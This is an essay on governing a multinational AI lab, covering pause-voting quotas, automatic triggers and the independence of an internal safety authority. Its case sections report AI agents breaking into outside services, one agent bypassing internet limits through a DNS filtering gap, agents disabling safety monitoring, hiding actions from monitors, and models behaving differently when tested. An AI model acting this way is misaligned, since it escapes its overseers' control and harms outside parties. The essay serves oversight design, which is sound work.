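A simple model shows what a low quota costs. Each of the nine members judges independently whether a run is dangerous. A member sees a real danger with probability 0.6 and sees a danger in a harmless run with probability 0.1. In both cases, with p as the relevant probability:

chance that exactly j members see a danger = (number of ways to choose j members out of nine) × p^j × (1 − p)^(9 − j)

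Adding up the results for every j that reaches the quota gives the chance of a pause.

| Votes needed to pause | Real danger leads to a pause | Harmless run leads to a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 61.3% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 90.1% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 73.3% | 0.09% |
| 6 | 48.3% | 0.006% |

A two-thirds quota for pausing would miss more than half of all real dangers, while a quota of one would stop most harmless runs. A quota of three would catch nearly all the dangers, with a modest risk of a needless pause at each checkpoint. That risk adds up over a run. A harmless run with ten checkpoints would have a 42% chance of at least one needless pause if the members judged afresh each time.

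The same members would vote to deploy a model if they saw no danger in it. A dangerous model would then get at least five votes 27% of the time, at least six 9.9% of the time and at least seven 2.5% of the time. A harmless model would get at least seven votes 94.7% of the time. MacAskill's plan for Forethought requires six of the nine founders to agree to deployment. If the founders judged danger as accurately as the members in this example, that rule alone would let through about one dangerous model in ten. The US veto would block some of these.

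The best number of votes to require for a pause depends on how common real dangers are and how much worse it is to miss one than to pause needlessly. Suppose one check in 20 concerns a real danger. If exactly three members think they see one, the odds are about 11 to 1 that it is a false alarm, so pausing is worthwhile if missing a danger is more than 11 times as bad as pausing needlessly. The odds of a false alarm rise to about 154 to 1 if only two members think they see a danger, and to about 2,080 to 1 if only one does.

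Wrongly continuing past a checkpoint might well be between 11 and 154 times as bad as wrongly pausing, because engineers have another chance to notice the danger at the next checkpoint. Three votes would then be the best quota for a pause. There is no second chance after weights are released. If a wrong release were, say, 500 times as bad as a wrong refusal, two objections should be enough to stop it, so a release would need eight of the nine votes. Governments will disagree about these ratios, but they can at least use the calculation to identify where they disagree.

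### When members share information or a bias

The results in the table depend on members making separate mistakes. In practice, most of them would read the same test report from the same laboratory. Suppose the lab's tests miss one danger in three, nobody notices the missed dangers, and each member recognises 90% of the rest. Each member alone still catches 60% of dangers, but the council catches about 67% whether a pause needs one vote or five. The same happens with false alarms. If a faulty test makes one harmless run in nine look dangerous, and each member believes the result 90% of the time, each member alone still has a false alarm rate of 10%, and the council pauses about 11% of harmless runs at any quota from one to five.

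In this situation, changing the number of votes required achieves almost nothing, and the members would do better to pay for a second set of tests by people who did not design the first.

A low quota for pausing partly protects a council whose members share a bias toward continuing. Suppose a rival lab is ahead and every government wants the run to finish, so that each of nine members has a 30% chance of recognizing a real danger and a 3% chance of seeing one in a harmless run. Requiring five votes to pause would then stop only 10% of dangerous runs, and requiring three would stop 54%. Requiring one vote would stop 96%, but it would also stop 24% of harmless runs.

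Alliances have a similar effect. If the five founders from the Five Eyes alliance shared their intelligence and always reached the same view, they could pause the lab by themselves under a quota of three. The council would then catch 79% of real dangers, down from 97.5%, and would pause 10.3% of harmless runs, up from 5.3%.

Members might also vote differently when they know their vote will settle the matter. Davenport and Winet (2022) argue in *Pivotal Voting* that the chance to tip a group's decision skews the outcome in juries and elsewhere. A joint lab could ask each government to submit its judgement before seeing the others', which would also make copying harder.

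### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why a power that any member can use alone is dangerous even when all members mean well. When several people can each take an action, and each estimates its value to everyone with a random error, the person who most overestimates the value of a harmful action is the most likely to take it. The paper compares this to an auction, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's worth.

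If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly thinking the action good, the probability that someone takes it is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In one of the paper's examples, the errors follow a bell curve and the action's true value is one standard deviation below zero. Each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% with four people and 79% with nine.

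In a joint lab, the obvious case is that any member with a copy of the weights could release them. If each of nine members has a 40% chance of thinking a dangerous model safe, there is a 99% chance that at least one would release it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and all had kept it secret, but in the late 1970s the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked it out and published it.

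The unilateralist's curse also applies to stopping something. Bostrom and colleagues describe the case in which any one person can spoil an initiative as formally equivalent, with the sign reversed. The most pessimistic member then decides, and good projects get stopped. A council in which any member can pause training alone has this problem, as the 61% in the table shows.

They suggest that members could share their evidence, or that each could require a higher estimated value before acting alone. With normally distributed values and errors of the same size, a lone actor should ignore estimates below 0.54 standard deviations if one other person could also act, and below 1 if three others could. In their five-person simulation, a simple majority vote came close to the result that perfect knowledge would give, because one extreme view does not affect the median judgement.

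Their comparison with a majority vote applies more directly to a permanent decision than to a two-week pause, so it is weaker evidence for letting a simple majority pause training. The simulation contains a single choice between acting and not acting, whereas a pause lets the members look again. They note that the curse is milder for actions that people can undo, though it can still waste resources and lead people to keep reversing each other's decisions.

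Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that the curse does much damage where good institutions exist. He argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the problem. Similarly, a lab could continue a training run despite a doubtful result if it trusted its later tests. Armstrong makes an exception for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI falls into all three categories. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, so later tests of an AI can themselves be dangerous.

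Another objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War against the presumed wishes of most people with access to them. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession to defend unilateral action. A lab can allow for lone dissenters without letting them stop training on their own. Any single member should be able to put evidence of a danger before the whole council, which does little harm if the evidence is wrong, but stopping would require more than one member.

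### Rules under which a decision stands unless members reject it

Several international organisations already let a minority get its way by making rejection difficult. The practice is known as reverse voting.

In a World Trade Organization dispute, a panel judges whether a member has broken its trade commitments. The members adopt the panel's report within 60 days of circulation unless a party appeals or the members decide by consensus not to adopt it. Consensus means that no member present formally objects, so the winning side can block such a decision by itself. Under the older tariff treaty, the losing side could block a report, which the European Economic Community conceded in 1988 might seem "illogical", according to *Arrested Norm Development*.

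The WTO's rule has a gap because an appeal suspends adoption of a ruling, and members appoint the appeal judges by ordinary consensus. The United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case. A losing party could then stop a ruling from being adopted by appealing it. A joint lab with a strong rule for pausing would have the same weakness if the pause depended on a report from experts whose appointment any member could block.

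The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a faster procedure, the "challenge inspection", which any state can request at a site in another state if it suspects a violation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's article *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the Executive Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection. This takes the votes of three quarters of all council members, or 31 of 41, and neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may take part in the decision. The council may reject a request only if it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and its discussions must not delay the inspectors.

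In a nine-member lab, a similar rule would come close to the three-vote quota. The member calling for a pause would not vote, and rejecting the call would take seven of the other eight, so the pause would stand if any two of them did not vote to reject it. The OPCW's rule is largely untested, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the organisation's first 25 years. States may have feared the political consequences of accusing another government, and members of a joint lab might hesitate for the same reason.

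The European Union tried reverse voting on budgets. After the debt crisis it adopted the "six-pack", a set of economic governance laws that the European Parliament's *Economic governance* (2011) summarises. One of them, Regulation 1173/2011, covers deposits and fines for euro-area states that break the budget rules. When the European Commission recommends such a penalty, it counts as adopted unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. Only euro-area ministers vote, excluding the minister from the state concerned.

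The rule made penalties hard to block but did not make anyone propose them. In 2016 the Commission recommended fines of zero for Spain and Portugal. The Inquirer's article on the 2024 reform, *New EU spending rules bring back debt discipline focus*, notes that no country was ever sanctioned for breaching the limits, because a fine would have worsened its difficulties. This record is a reason to let governments pause a lab's training directly, without waiting for its managers to recommend it.

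### Pausing to catch up

The main objection to a low quota for pausing is that members could pause training for reasons unrelated to safety. A government whose companies trail the lab would gain from every week the lab's chips stood idle. Another might offer to drop its safety concerns in return for a larger share of construction contracts. Bostrom and colleagues leave this out of their model, which assumes that everyone acts for the common good.

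If two of the nine members always voted to pause, a quota of three would be reached whenever one of the other seven judged a run dangerous, and harmless runs would be stopped 52% of the time. A quota of four would stop 15% of harmless runs and still catch 98% of real dangers, while a quota of five would stop 2.6% and catch 90%. A lab of close allies could therefore use a lower quota, but it would need to raise it if rivals joined.

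One way to limit abuse of a low threshold for pausing is to make members give reasons. WTO members that object to a panel report must explain their objections in writing at least ten days before the meeting, and a state that requests a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention must provide the information behind its suspicion. Members voting for a pause could likewise have to cite a particular test result or incident and name the test that would settle the matter. This would stop members from calling a pause without any evidence, but any competent government could find something worrying in a frontier model to justify one.

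Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council also reviews each challenge inspection afterwards. It considers whether the requesting state abused its right and, if so, whether that state should pay some of the cost. A lab could likewise charge members for chips left idle by a pause, but it would have to charge only those that acted in bad faith. If a pause took three votes and one check in 20 involved a real danger, about half of all pauses would be needless even if every member were honest. Members that expected to be charged for every needless pause would stop calling pauses.

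A better deterrent may be to make the pause apply to the members that call it. They would have to stop comparable training at home, including by their own companies, for as long as the lab was idle. Bostrom and colleagues make a related suggestion that if a nation wants to vote on a shared project but intends to ignore the result, the others might fairly exclude it. Pausing the callers' own training would require reliable inspection of their data centres, and it would not deter a member that has no AI industry and only wants concessions.

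### Ending a pause

Whatever the motive, the damage depends on how long the pause lasts. A treaty might require one third of the votes to start a pause and two thirds to lift it, which means 34 and 67 votes in a council with 100. Any group that can start a pause leaves the other members with at most 66 votes, so they can't lift it unless someone in the group votes with them. In the imaginary lab where A holds 40 of the 100 votes, A alone or B and C together could keep all training stopped for years.

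With nine equal votes, the minority's power is slightly weaker. Three members can start a pause, and the other six can lift it only if all six vote to do so. Four members can keep the lab paused indefinitely, even if the other five want to resume. If the rules allow repeated calls, three members can start a new pause as soon as the others lift the old one.

A time limit solves most of this, because members who want to continue the pause must then find the votes to renew it. The treaty must also specify what happens when the limit expires. A WTO panel may suspend its work for up to 12 months at the complaining party's request, but after that its authority lapses and the case is over. If a lab copied this clause, a pause that expired would end the training run. A pause can also end with an event instead of on a set date. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to halt research on recombinant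 DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The halt held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming.

Renewal can also require more votes each time. For nine members with equal votes, the rules might look like this:

| Step | Votes needed | Lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run outside the yearly plan | 5 | Until the next checkpoint |
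| Pause | 3 | Two weeks |
| Lift the pause early | 7 | |
| Renew the pause for the first time | 5 | One month |
| Renew it again | 6 | One month each time |
| Deploy a model | 7 | Until the council withdraws it |
| Release the weights | 8 | Permanently |

If each member could join only two calls for a pause a year, three members acting together could idle the lab for at most four weeks a year without wider support. Losing about half the length of a two-month training run would be a real loss, but the other members could plan for it. The lab could reduce the loss further by using the chips during a pause for safety tests or for running existing models.

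The higher quota for renewal brings back the problem that the low quota was meant to solve. If the members learn nothing new in the two weeks, only 73% of real dangers will get the five votes needed to continue the pause, and the lab will resume the other dangerous runs. But if further testing gives each member a 90% chance of recognizing a real danger, at least five will vote to renew the pause 99.9% of the time. The length of the first pause should therefore depend on how long the necessary tests take. If they take three weeks, a two-week limit would force governments to vote a week before the results arrive.

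## When should a pause start without a vote?

Even with a quota of three, governments have to learn of a danger, judge it and agree to act before anything stops. That may take days, and an agent that has escaped its test environment can do a lot of damage in a few hours. With a trigger, the work would stop automatically, and the council would vote only on when to restart it.

### The parts of a trigger

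The members would have to agree in advance on what the lab measures, who measures it, what work stops, for how long, and who can lift the pause and by what vote.

OpenAI adopted something close to a trigger in August 2026. Under the rules in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), software monitors its most capable models whenever they are trained or tested with tools, such as a program that runs code. If the software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But the rule relies on staff to stop the run, and it doesn't set the length of the pause or the conditions for lifting it. Nine governments might argue for weeks about these details, which a company's managers can settle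 on the day.

### Rules and discretion

Alternatively, the council could decide each case as it arises, when it knows more. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that a government that always makes the best decision for the moment can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule, even if it is well informed and well meaning. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain. It can announce that it will not pay for dams, but people build anyway because they expect it to give in once there are enough houses to make dams worth the cost.

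A joint lab could have the same problem. Suppose the council announces that it will pause any model that reaches a certain level of hacking skill until the lab has secured it. When such a model arrives, the members have already paid for it and a rival may be close behind, so continuing with a few extra precautions looks like the better choice. A director who expects this has less reason to spend money on security beforehand than one who knows that a trigger will automatically pause an unsecured model.

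The comparison is imperfect, because Kydland and Prescott assumed that the government understands the economy. A council would still be learning what its models can do, so it might write a bad rule. Kydland and Prescott also suggested delaying changes to a rule, for example by two years for monetary and fiscal rules. A council could adapt this by tightening a trigger immediately but loosening it only for training runs that had not yet started.

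### How company commitments held up

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It dropped this promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on. That may be right for a single company, but the reversal also shows how weak a promise is when the company that made it can withdraw it. A treaty would be harder to change, though members of a joint lab with a strong outside rival would probably hear the same argument.

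In mid-August Anthropic still said its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

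OpenAI paused work several times. In July it stopped internal access to a model built for long tasks, which had misbehaved in ways its tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face that month also got into four other services. OpenAI then halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It cited the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that matches safeguards to capabilities. OpenAI made this decision itself, and a White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration it would delay Astra's release.

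OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, by which time it had put stricter security requirements in place. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical level and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the company's internet restrictions while searching for information about a blogger, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It used a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into addresses, to send questions to a public chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff were confused about whether to stop it, and did so by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule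 applied to this alert, they missed the deadline by about two hours.

OpenAI abandoned that model's training and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It planned to resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its systems with more simulated attacks. During these tests, OpenAI's own agents escaped from closed environments and reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

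In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had been more deceptive than its predecessors in internal tests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. This decision affected deployment and did not depend on the training pause.

These cases are some evidence for discretion, since OpenAI stopped expensive work without a treaty or regulator forcing it to. But its main pauses followed incidents, and the company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. A joint lab's members would also need much longer to agree than OpenAI's managers.

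### What a lab can measure in 2026

**A capability threshold.** Astra would meet OpenAI's Critical threshold if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. No single test measures this, so OpenAI combined automated tests with expert assessments. It first said that Astra might meet the threshold, and 25 days later it said that Astra did. That gap is nearly half the length of a two-month run. A trigger would therefore work better if it started the pause when the lab could no longer rule out a dangerous capability.

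The automated tests also have problems. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data had contaminated this result, so it built a new test from 20 newer vulnerabilities. Such a small test gives noisy results. If a trigger required success on at least half of 20 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 40% would set it off 24% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 60% would fail to set it off 13% of the time. With 100 tasks, both error rates would fall below 3%.

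**A confirmed security breach** is clear evidence, so it would rarely trigger a pause wrongly, but the lab might discover it weeks too late. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. By October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

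**An agent acting outside its permitted scope.** Software can reliably check whether an agent has contacted a forbidden website. OpenAI also counts the pursuit of goals beyond reasonable expectations as misalignment, which is much harder to check. The drafters would have to decide whether failed attempts count. In September, the restrictions blocked the agent's attempts to reach other search engines and then a chatbot directly, before it found the DNS route. A trigger that counted blocked attempts would have stopped the run earlier, but it would also have stopped other runs for harmless mistakes. Monitoring also takes extra compute, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the compute used to run the monitored models.

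**A missed safety report** is the easiest trigger to measure, because a report either arrives by its deadline or doesn't. But a report can arrive on time and still omit important information. OpenAI's agents made a reported 15,000 or more edits to a German coding forum, and the company did not disclose this because it considered the incident similar to others it had already described. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI's admission that there is no clear standard for reporting such events. The members would therefore have to define what a report must contain, including the number of blocked and successful attempts to leave the test environment.

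### A UN consequence that no veto could stop

The UN Security Council applied reverse voting to sanctions in 2015, when it endorsed the Iran nuclear deal in Resolution 2231. The resolution lifted UN sanctions and created a procedure for restoring them, known as "snapback". A state in the deal could notify the council that another participant had seriously broken its commitments. Unless the council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted, they would return. A permanent member could veto that resolution but not the return of the sanctions.

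France, Germany and the UK gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the council's 15 votes, with nine against and two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the arrangement for six months failed by the same margin on 26 September, and the sanctions returned the next day, New York time.

Iran, Russia and China rejected the notice as invalid, arguing that the three European states had broken the deal themselves and had not completed its procedure for resolving disputes. In October they declared that Resolution 2231 had expired. The European states and the US consider the restored sanctions binding. The US had also tried to use snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Most council members said that it was no longer a participant, and the council took no action.

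Snapback prevented a veto but did not settle whether the notice was valid. A joint lab should therefore specify who can report that a trigger has fired and who resolves disputes about it, and keep the run paused until they do. Enforcement would be easier for the lab than for the Security Council, because the lab could stop its own machines, while sanctions work only if many governments enforce them. But a member that controlled the data centre could still refuse to stop the run.

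### Stale thresholds, gaming and false alarms

One objection is that thresholds go out of date. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considers its original Preparedness Framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. OpenAI used milder language in its own August post, promising an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. A capability threshold also loses its value once a model crosses it, because every later model will probably cross it too. The council could set the next threshold in the same vote that ends the pause. If members could not agree on one, the old threshold would trigger a pause for the next model.

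People could also game the thresholds. The managers might choose easy tests, and a member government that wanted to slow the lab might stage a breach. The model itself could game them too, and this may be the hardest case to deal with. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, and that access to the weights and training logs does not solve this. OpenAI tested two models on tasks where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI sees this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, but a model that was better at recognising tests would produce the same result. The best defence is to combine tests with triggers based on real events, such as network traffic, and to have people outside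 the training team design the tests.

False alarms could badly disrupt the lab's work. Suppose its agents run 100,000 sessions a day and the monitor wrongly raises its most serious alert once in every 10,000 sessions. If staff clear 95% of these alerts within 30 minutes, the rest will still cause a pause every two days on average. A lab that stopped all its work for 72 hours each time would hardly ever run. Pausing only the affected session or run would be much less disruptive, and the lab could save wider pauses for confirmed events.

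### Starting by trigger and ending by vote

For a lab with nine equal votes, a mixed rule could look like this:

| Trigger | What stops | First pause |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cannot clear a serious alert within 30 minutes | The affected run | 72 hours |
| The lab confirms a breach | All training and tool use by models at least as capable as the one involved | Two weeks |
| The lab cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold | Further training and unsupervised internal use of that model | Two weeks |
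| A safety report is late | New runs, and current runs at their next checkpoint | Until a complete report arrives |

The managers could end a pause caused by an alert if someone independent certified that the alert was false. A pause caused by a late report could also end without a vote. Seven votes could end any other pause early, and five would be enough after the first period, but without those five the work would stay stopped. A pause called by three members should lapse unless the council renews it, because they might have called it for political reasons. A pause that followed a measured event can reasonably continue until a majority is willing to lift it.

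Ending a pause early needs more votes because the members would have little evidence beyond what triggered the pause. After two weeks of testing they should recognise a real danger more reliably, so letting a simple majority end the pause is less risky. In a council with weighted votes, resuming work after the first period should also take a simple majority, because under a two-thirds rule the largest member might be able to keep the lab closed indefinitely after a single accident.

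The rule would also have to exempt the work needed to end the pause. OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its own systems during the September pause, and a lab that stopped all use of its models could not run such tests. The exemption should cover only named tests in isolated environments, with a compute limit, so that managers could not continue ordinary training and call it safety research.

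## What powers should the lab's internal safety authority have?

If a pause is to end without a vote, someone independent must certify that the alert was false. Someone must also check that "safety research" done during a pause is not ordinary training. A joint lab would probably give both jobs to its safety authority. The authority's influence would depend on its formal powers and on how easily the managers or a member government could punish it for using them.

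### From information to a final veto

A safety authority could have any of five powers. A wrong decision would either let a dangerous model through or stop a harmless one.

| Power | What the authority can do | Cost in time | Who answers for a wrong call |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Read test results, logs and incident reports | None | The director |
| To advise | Give an opinion before a decision | None if it works alongside the testers | Whoever made the decision |
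| To delay | Stop work for a fixed period, say two weeks | About a quarter of a two-month run | The authority for the delay, the council for what follows |
| To veto, subject to override | Stop work until the council votes to continue | The time needed to call a vote, or longer if the vote fails | The authority for objecting, each government for its vote to override |
| To veto finally | Stop work for as long as it likes | No limit | The authority alone |

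Rost uses the scholar Mark Bovens's test of accountability, under which outsiders must be able to see what an organisation does, make it justify itself before a competent body, and rely on that body to impose consequences. A safety authority that only receives information meets the first condition. One that advises can meet the second if the director has to reply, but only the power to delay or veto would let it impose consequences on the lab.

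Advisers who lose an argument can do little except resign. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes how Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans in 2022 for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board. Nine of the eleven members resigned, which effectively ended the board.

A power to delay can turn into a veto if the authority can renew the delay whenever it expires. A treaty could prevent this by allowing only one delay based on the same evidence.

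### NASA, ITER and CERN

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts, because foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing at launch. Engineers had asked for images of the wing during the flight, but managers did not pursue the requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the safety staff had been largely silent and had depended on the shuttle programme for money. It recommended that an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule, decide on any exception to the technical requirements.

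NASA created the authority, and a new administrator, Michael Griffin, soon reorganised it. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both recorded a "no-go" for the next shuttle launch because foam could still come off the tank. Griffin overruled them, arguing that the danger was mainly to the vehicle, since the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two officials did not appeal, for the same reason. The shuttle flew safely that July, but this is little evidence that Griffin was right, since a launch with a one in 50 chance of disaster would usually succeed too. Everyone did know, however, who had objected, who had overruled them and why.

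France's nuclear regulator had a stronger power over ITER, which must follow French nuclear safety law. The regulator had set a "hold point" before the welding of the reactor's vacuum vessel, because the welding would be very hard to undo. Builders must stop at a hold point until the regulator agrees that they can continue. In January 2022 it refused to release the hold point, and the ITER council had no vote on that decision. The regulator doubted ITER's radiation calculations and whether the building could bear the weight of extra shielding, and it noted that some sections of the vessel did not fit together properly.

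Later that year ITER's managers announced that the sections needed major repairs, and in 2023 workers lifted out one they had already installed. In 2024 the managers proposed delaying the start of research until 2034. The regulator was only one cause of the delay. The repairs would probably have been harder if the sections had already been welded.

An AI lab could likewise accept the rulings of its host country's regulator. The regulator would not depend on the director, but one member's officials would have a final veto over a project that all the members paid for. ITER's members can accept this partly because the people most at risk live near the reactor. An AI model could harm people in any member state, so the other governments would have less reason to leave the judgement to the host.

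Before starting the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, CERN relied on advice to address some people's fears that particle collisions would create dangerous objects such as tiny black holes. Five physicists, four of them from CERN, reviewed the risk and found none, mainly because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions on Earth for billions of years without harm. A committee of scientists that advises CERN's council endorsed the review.

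The reviewers had no power to stop CERN's collider. They found no danger, so nobody knows whether CERN would have acted on an unfavourable report. Their advice was also easier to trust because other physicists could check the argument about cosmic rays, whereas outsiders can rarely check a lab's tests of an unreleased AI model.

### What AI companies had by late 2026

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, advises the company's leaders on whether a model is safe enough. Since 2024, the board's Safety and Security Committee has had the power to delay a release. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September, warned in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

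Such a committee needs people inside the company to tell it about problems. Schuett and colleagues point out that board members often work part-time and rely on management for information. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to four layers of oversight, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists as internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both. The committee must make sure the company fixes any problems, but the accord does not explicitly let it stop a training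 run. The accord also leaves each company to find its own auditor and does not prescribe a testing method. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* adds that nobody can legally enforce the accord, and that President Trump was considering a ten-member safety committee but had not explained how it would work.

Outside evaluators gained more access during the year. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with employee-like access.

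Anthropic began in October by giving six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is generous, because banks cannot choose their regulators, who can impose penalties.

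In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but objects that they cover only short pilots and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. The assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

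As the companies describe these arrangements, no outside evaluator can delay a training run or a release. Evaluators' influence comes from what they can publish, and Anthropic limited even that in an early case. METR freely published its overall conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

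### Conditions of independence

**Appointment and dismissal.** A company that chooses its own evaluators can avoid strict ones. In a joint lab, the council could appoint the head of the safety authority by seven votes out of nine, from a shortlist drawn up by national science academies. Limiting the head to a single six-year term would remove the temptation to please whoever decides on renewal. Dismissal should require eight votes and proof of misconduct or incapacity, and the lab's director should have no say in it.

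**Money, staff and compute.** Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. An internal authority inevitably depends on the lab's budget, but the treaty could guarantee it a fixed share, perhaps 3% of spending and 5% of compute. Without its own compute, it could not repeat the managers' tests. It should also hire its own staff, because engineers on loan from the training team would have to go back to working for the managers they had criticised.

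The authority should have **direct access** to models, logs and messages without asking permission. Anthropic doesn't share its model architecture (the design of the network) with METR, an outside evaluator. This could hide a safety problem, because some designs might make a model's reasoning harder to follow. A company has trade secrets to protect from outsiders, but a joint lab has no such reason to hide its designs from its own safety authority.

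**The right to report.** The head of the authority should be able to write to the council at any time without the director's approval. Otherwise governments might receive only the managers' version. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic considered it plausible in a private version of the same report that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which could read both versions, put one indicator at 1.97. In a joint lab, the council should see such reports in full, while the public could receive a redacted version that states which conclusions rest on hidden evidence.

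**Protection for staff who object.** In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to its safety committees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny working with outsiders beyond their mandates and report that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information. OpenAI denies that safety concerns played any part, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the dismissals might keep colleagues silent either way.

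Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company's ethics board could act as a trusted contact for whistleblowers, though they warn that this could easily make things worse. Whistleblowers would have to be able to speak to the board confidentially. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo would not allow this, because Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list.

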